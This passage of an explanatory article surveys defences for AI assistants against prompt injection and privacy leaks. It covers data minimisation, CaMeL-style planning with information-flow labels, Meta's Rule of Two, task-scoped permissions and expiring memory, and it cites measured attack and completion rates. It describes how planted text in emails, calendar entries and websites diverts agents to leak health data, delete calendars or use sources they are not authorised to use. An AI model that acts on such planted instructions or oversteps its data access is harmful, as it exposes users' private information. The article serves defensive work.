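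Leaks were most common when the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Priya's assistant would probably reveal less by choosing a time on the clinic's booking form than by writing an email explaining why she wants an appointment.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to filter the data first, but it did not work well. AirGapAgent reported better results, but its filter chose from 26 neatly labelled details, while this one had to remove sensitive remarks from long conversations. A real mailbox is more like those conversations, so a filter would probably perform worse on one than it did in AirGapAgent's tests.

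The paper's claim that models protect privacy better when asked about it than when acting as agents needs correcting. The privacy scores in that comparison are identical to the agents' task-completion rates elsewhere in the paper, which looks like a mistake. With the correct scores, the claim holds for GPT-4o, which gave the right answer 92% of the time when asked but avoided leaks in only 64% of tasks. But both Llama models did better as agents than when asked.

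*GapLeak* (November 2026) raises a more basic objection to data minimisation, which limits what an agent may use but often leaves other data within its reach. An agent that lacks something it needs to finish a task may look for it in sources it isn't authorised to use, and misleading guidance on a website can then get it to disclose what it finds. Instructing agents to use only the minimum data partially reduced this problem but made them complete fewer tasks.

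*GapLeak* includes AirGapAgent among the designs with this weakness. The criticism is fair for an assistant that can open the whole mailbox at any time. It applies less to AirGapAgent as its designers tested it, because the conversation model could get more data only by asking the user.

### Planning before reading

A filter limits what a stranger can learn, but it does not stop planted text from making an assistant do something harmful, such as deleting Priya's calendar. Newer models resist such text better than older ones, though not completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

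CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that a model will sometimes give in and limits what happens next. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works, which for Priya's booking would be as follows:

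1. A planning model reads Priya's request and none of the outside text. It writes a plan in the form of a short computer program: find the clinic's reply, extract the times on offer, compare them with her calendar and answer.
2. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, carries out the plan and operates the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from the clinic's email, the interpreter passes the email to a reading model that has no tools. This model returns information in a fixed form, such as a list of times.
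4. The interpreter labels that list with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before using any tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules, and either allows the action or refuses it.

If the clinic's email contains planted text telling the assistant to forward Priya's test results, the reading model might follow the instruction, but it cannot send anything or change the plan. It can still return false information, such as the wrong reply address. The labels address this by letting a rule forbid sending health details to an address that came from an untrusted email.

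When a system of this kind combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for readers:

*who may read the combination = who may read the first piece ∩ who may read the second*

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. If Priya and the clinic may read her symptoms, and Priya and her employer may read her work calendar, only Priya may read a note that mixes the two. Strictly applied, the rule also puts the calendar's label on a list of only her free hours, so the assistant would need her permission to send that list to the clinic, even though free hours are harmless.

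### Later versions of CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses similar labels but is more flexible. Its planning model can read untrusted text when necessary, and the system then restricts what the model may do.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. A rule for Priya's booking might be:

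*always (the assistant books a time → Priya has approved that time)*

A checking program explores every path through the plan. If a path breaks the rule, the program returns it to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. A bad plan therefore fails before it sends or changes anything. The method simplifies loops cautiously, so it can reject safe plans.

CaMeL's protection may be incomplete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a similar agent on a mathematical model of information flow, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and found that some kinds of task were possible only with less strict rules.

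### The cost in failed tasks and delay

Most of these systems' designers test them on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, and 949 combinations of a task and a planted attack. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, but this figure is second-hand, and the reference they give for it leads to an unrelated paper. Kolluri and colleagues write that defences of this type have reduced completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

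Tasks often fail when the right steps depend on what a message says. If Priya tells her assistant to do whatever the clinic's email asks, the planning model cannot write a plan without reading the email. The assistant then has to refuse, ask her what to do, or relax its rules.

Kolluri's team, most of it at Microsoft, argues that completion rates alone are an unfair comparison. An unprotected assistant in serious use would ask for approval before every action with consequences, while one with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. The researchers built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. It knows the rules and plans around them. They ran it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

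| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, a newer model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and required 19.2 user approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% and required 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks but interrupted the user about half as often. If the test used all 97 tasks, Prudentia needed about one approval for every four completed tasks, and FIDES needed about one for every two.

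An agent can be protected without completing fewer tasks. In another test, text planted on simulated websites diverted unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. It never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agents with every model. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent did not need to read what strangers had written.

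There is less evidence about delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails with a separate model could take more than ten seconds, but they calculated this from published GPT-4 response times and did not measure it.

CaMeL is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan before it saw the screen, with a branch for each situation it expected. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The system processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES processed 29.6 times as much, because it consulted the planning model again at every step.

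They report that their design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected one solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt rate would matter more to a person who wants one appointment booked.

False content on the screen could still mislead the agent into taking a harmful branch of its own plan, and the extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. The researchers had left out CaMeL's rules about data because a rule that makes sense for "send an email" has no obvious equivalent for a click at a certain point on the screen.

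### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an assistant. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives them a simpler test to apply to the assistant they have. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these powers in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
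- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three powers should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. Meta acknowledges Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration. Meta's third power is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send no data out, such as deleting a calendar entry.

Priya's booking uses all three: the clinic's email, her health details and the ability to reply. Her assistant could follow the rule in several ways:

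| What the developer restricts | How the booking would work | What Priya gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads only messages from senders she trusts | Help with a clinic she hasn't used before |
| B | It deals with the clinic without access to her files or calendar | She has to supply the details and free times herself |
| C | It drafts the reply, and she approves it before it goes | A booking made while she is busy |

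A message from a trusted sender can still be unsafe, since an attacker who has broken into the clinic's mail could write from its real address. The last option seems the most practical for a single appointment, because she has to read only one short message.

An agent's powers can also change during a session. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The developer has to be careful about what passes from one stage to the next, because any text the agent has read may still contain planted instructions. An agent that keeps such text is still handling untrusted input.

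Meta uses hypothetical examples and gives no test results. It also warns that the rule covers only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An agent that follows the rule can still give the user false information or make an ordinary mistake.

### Permissions that end with the task

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, even if it has already followed a planted instruction. In a simple version, a model chooses the necessary tools based on the user's request before the agent starts work. For Priya's booking, the model might allow the agent to read the calendar and send mail but not open files. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o agent restricted in this way completed 83.7% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack and 72.5% under attack. But a planted instruction could still lead the agent to misuse any tool it has, such as the one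 for sending mail.

*TraceGrant* (2026) limits each permission to a particular action. In its example, a user asks for a meeting at 10:00, or at 16:00 if the earlier time is taken. The description of a calendar event contains planted text telling the agent to send data and delete email. The system lets the calendar's contents change the meeting time to 16:00, because the user's request allowed for that, but does not let them add permission to use email. The agent gets permission to create one meeting, and creating it uses up the permission.

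*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) enforces similar limits with a programming language. Its system, TACIT, requires the agent to write a program for each step. A compiler checks the program before it runs and rejects any attempt to use a permission outside the block of code that requested it. Access to a folder therefore ends when that block finishes, and a later step has to request it again.

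TACIT also keeps the contents of private files from the agent's main model, which runs in the cloud. A separate, trusted model on the user's side can read them. Priya could ask for a summary of her test results and see it on her screen, while the cloud model received only a row of asterisks.

The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of them, somebody had planted instructions in the files. In the other 11, the user's own request tried to extract secrets. Without TACIT's protection for private files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 11 trials. With the protection, neither model leaked any secrets, and Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks while MiniMax completed 90.0%.

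TACIT blocked every attack except one on tasks adapted from AgentDojo. In customer-service tests, agents that wrote programs for TACIT did slightly better than agents that used tools in the usual way. In a programming test, one agent using TACIT did slightly worse, solving 41.7% of problems instead of 43.3%. These results are the best evidence so far that strong limits need not greatly reduce the number of tasks agents complete, although developers first have to write TACIT's rules for each kind of work. The protection also weakens when the agent starts an outside program, which the compiler cannot check.

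### Memory that expires or stays with its task

Priya may want her assistant to remember her clinic, her preference for mornings and her nervousness about needles. Remembering these details makes the assistant more useful, which is a real objection to minimisation. AirGapAgent offers a compromise by keeping all the user's data but releasing only what each task needs. However, anyone who gets around this filter can still take all the data.

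Expiry makes the store smaller, and separation by task limits how much of it one session can reach:

*notes within reach = notes written per day × days kept ÷ number of separate compartments*

Suppose the assistant writes two notes a day. After two years it has 1,460, and a session hijacked by planted text could draw on all of them. If notes expire after 30 days, 60 remain. If the assistant also divides those equally among ten compartments, such as health, work and travel, a hijacked session limited to one compartment can reach six notes.

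The six could still be the most sensitive ones, since a booking with a doctor opens the health compartment. A short expiry also means the assistant will forget which clinic Priya uses. A developer could keep a few lasting facts with her agreement and delete the rest, including her symptoms, after the appointment. Expiry also depends on deletion, which was unreliable in Jarin and colleagues' tests.

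Separate compartments need a check that the model cannot override. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes that, before any memories enter the model's context, the system decide which ones the audience may receive. In Priya's case, notes from conversations with her doctor would not reach the model while it was writing to her employer.

Notes that are harmless on their own can also reveal something in combination, as with a pattern of life. A monthly appointment at a certain hospital, a new diet and a cancelled holiday might together suggest a diagnosis that Priya never mentioned. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a test for privacy risks that arise this way across sessions.

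### Approval requests that people stop reading

AirGapAgent, FIDES, Prudentia and the Rule of Two all rely on the user to decide difficult cases. Kolluri and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they approve them without thinking. Meta also lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as a way its Rule of Two can fail.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how many requests each agent made. They assumed that the person would answer these requests correctly and did not test real users, so their finding that no attacks succeeded depends partly on that assumption.

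Fewer approval requests should help, though each one may then matter more. Prudentia can ask the user to trust a whole email instead of approving every action that follows from it. For an email listing ten tasks, the user answers one question rather than ten. But if the email also contains planted text, one careless approval lets the agent act on that too.

Tallam and Miller suggest that the approval an assistant needs should depend on the risk of the action. The assistant could read open calendar entries without asking, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file within the user's own account, and require stronger approval before sending email or money. The wording of the request also matters. "Send your name, phone number and reason for visit to this clinic for Tuesday at 9:00?" gives Priya details to check that "Allow the assistant to continue?" leaves out.

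### Malware that acts as the user

These designs do little against malware on Priya's computer. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and say that FIDES and CaMeL assume the same. The malware in the 2025 Nx attack gave instructions to AI assistants as if it were the user. CaMeL would presumably have accepted such an instruction as a genuine request and planned how to carry it out.

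An infostealer like the one that hit an OpenClaw user copies files directly from the disk without using the assistant, so a filter between the memory and the model does not stop it. If notes expire, there are fewer to steal, but storing them in separate compartments on the same disk does not help unless each compartment has its own access protection. Recall's encryption provides such protection, but it is hard to combine with an assistant that works unattended.

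Narrow permissions can help if they do not depend on the model's judgement, as with Gemini's folder limits in the Nx attack. But such permissions do not restrict the malware's own code.

### What products use in late 2026

Approval requests are the most widely adopted of these measures. Kolluri and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot among the products that ask a person to confirm consequential actions. Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor can read information without asking but needs approval to use other tools. Google added more confirmations to Gemini in 2025.

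There is much less public evidence that commercial assistants use the stronger designs. Google and Microsoft have released code for CaMeL and FIDES, but this does not show that Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot uses these designs. TACIT is also open source, and developers can connect it to existing agents such as Claude Code without modifying the agents.

Companies have started to recommend that their customers give agents narrower permissions. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions an agent may take. It tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

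A general-purpose assistant is harder to restrict than one built for a single job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". A clinic's booking assistant could easily work within that limit because it only has to book appointments, whereas Priya's assistant also has to do her taxes.
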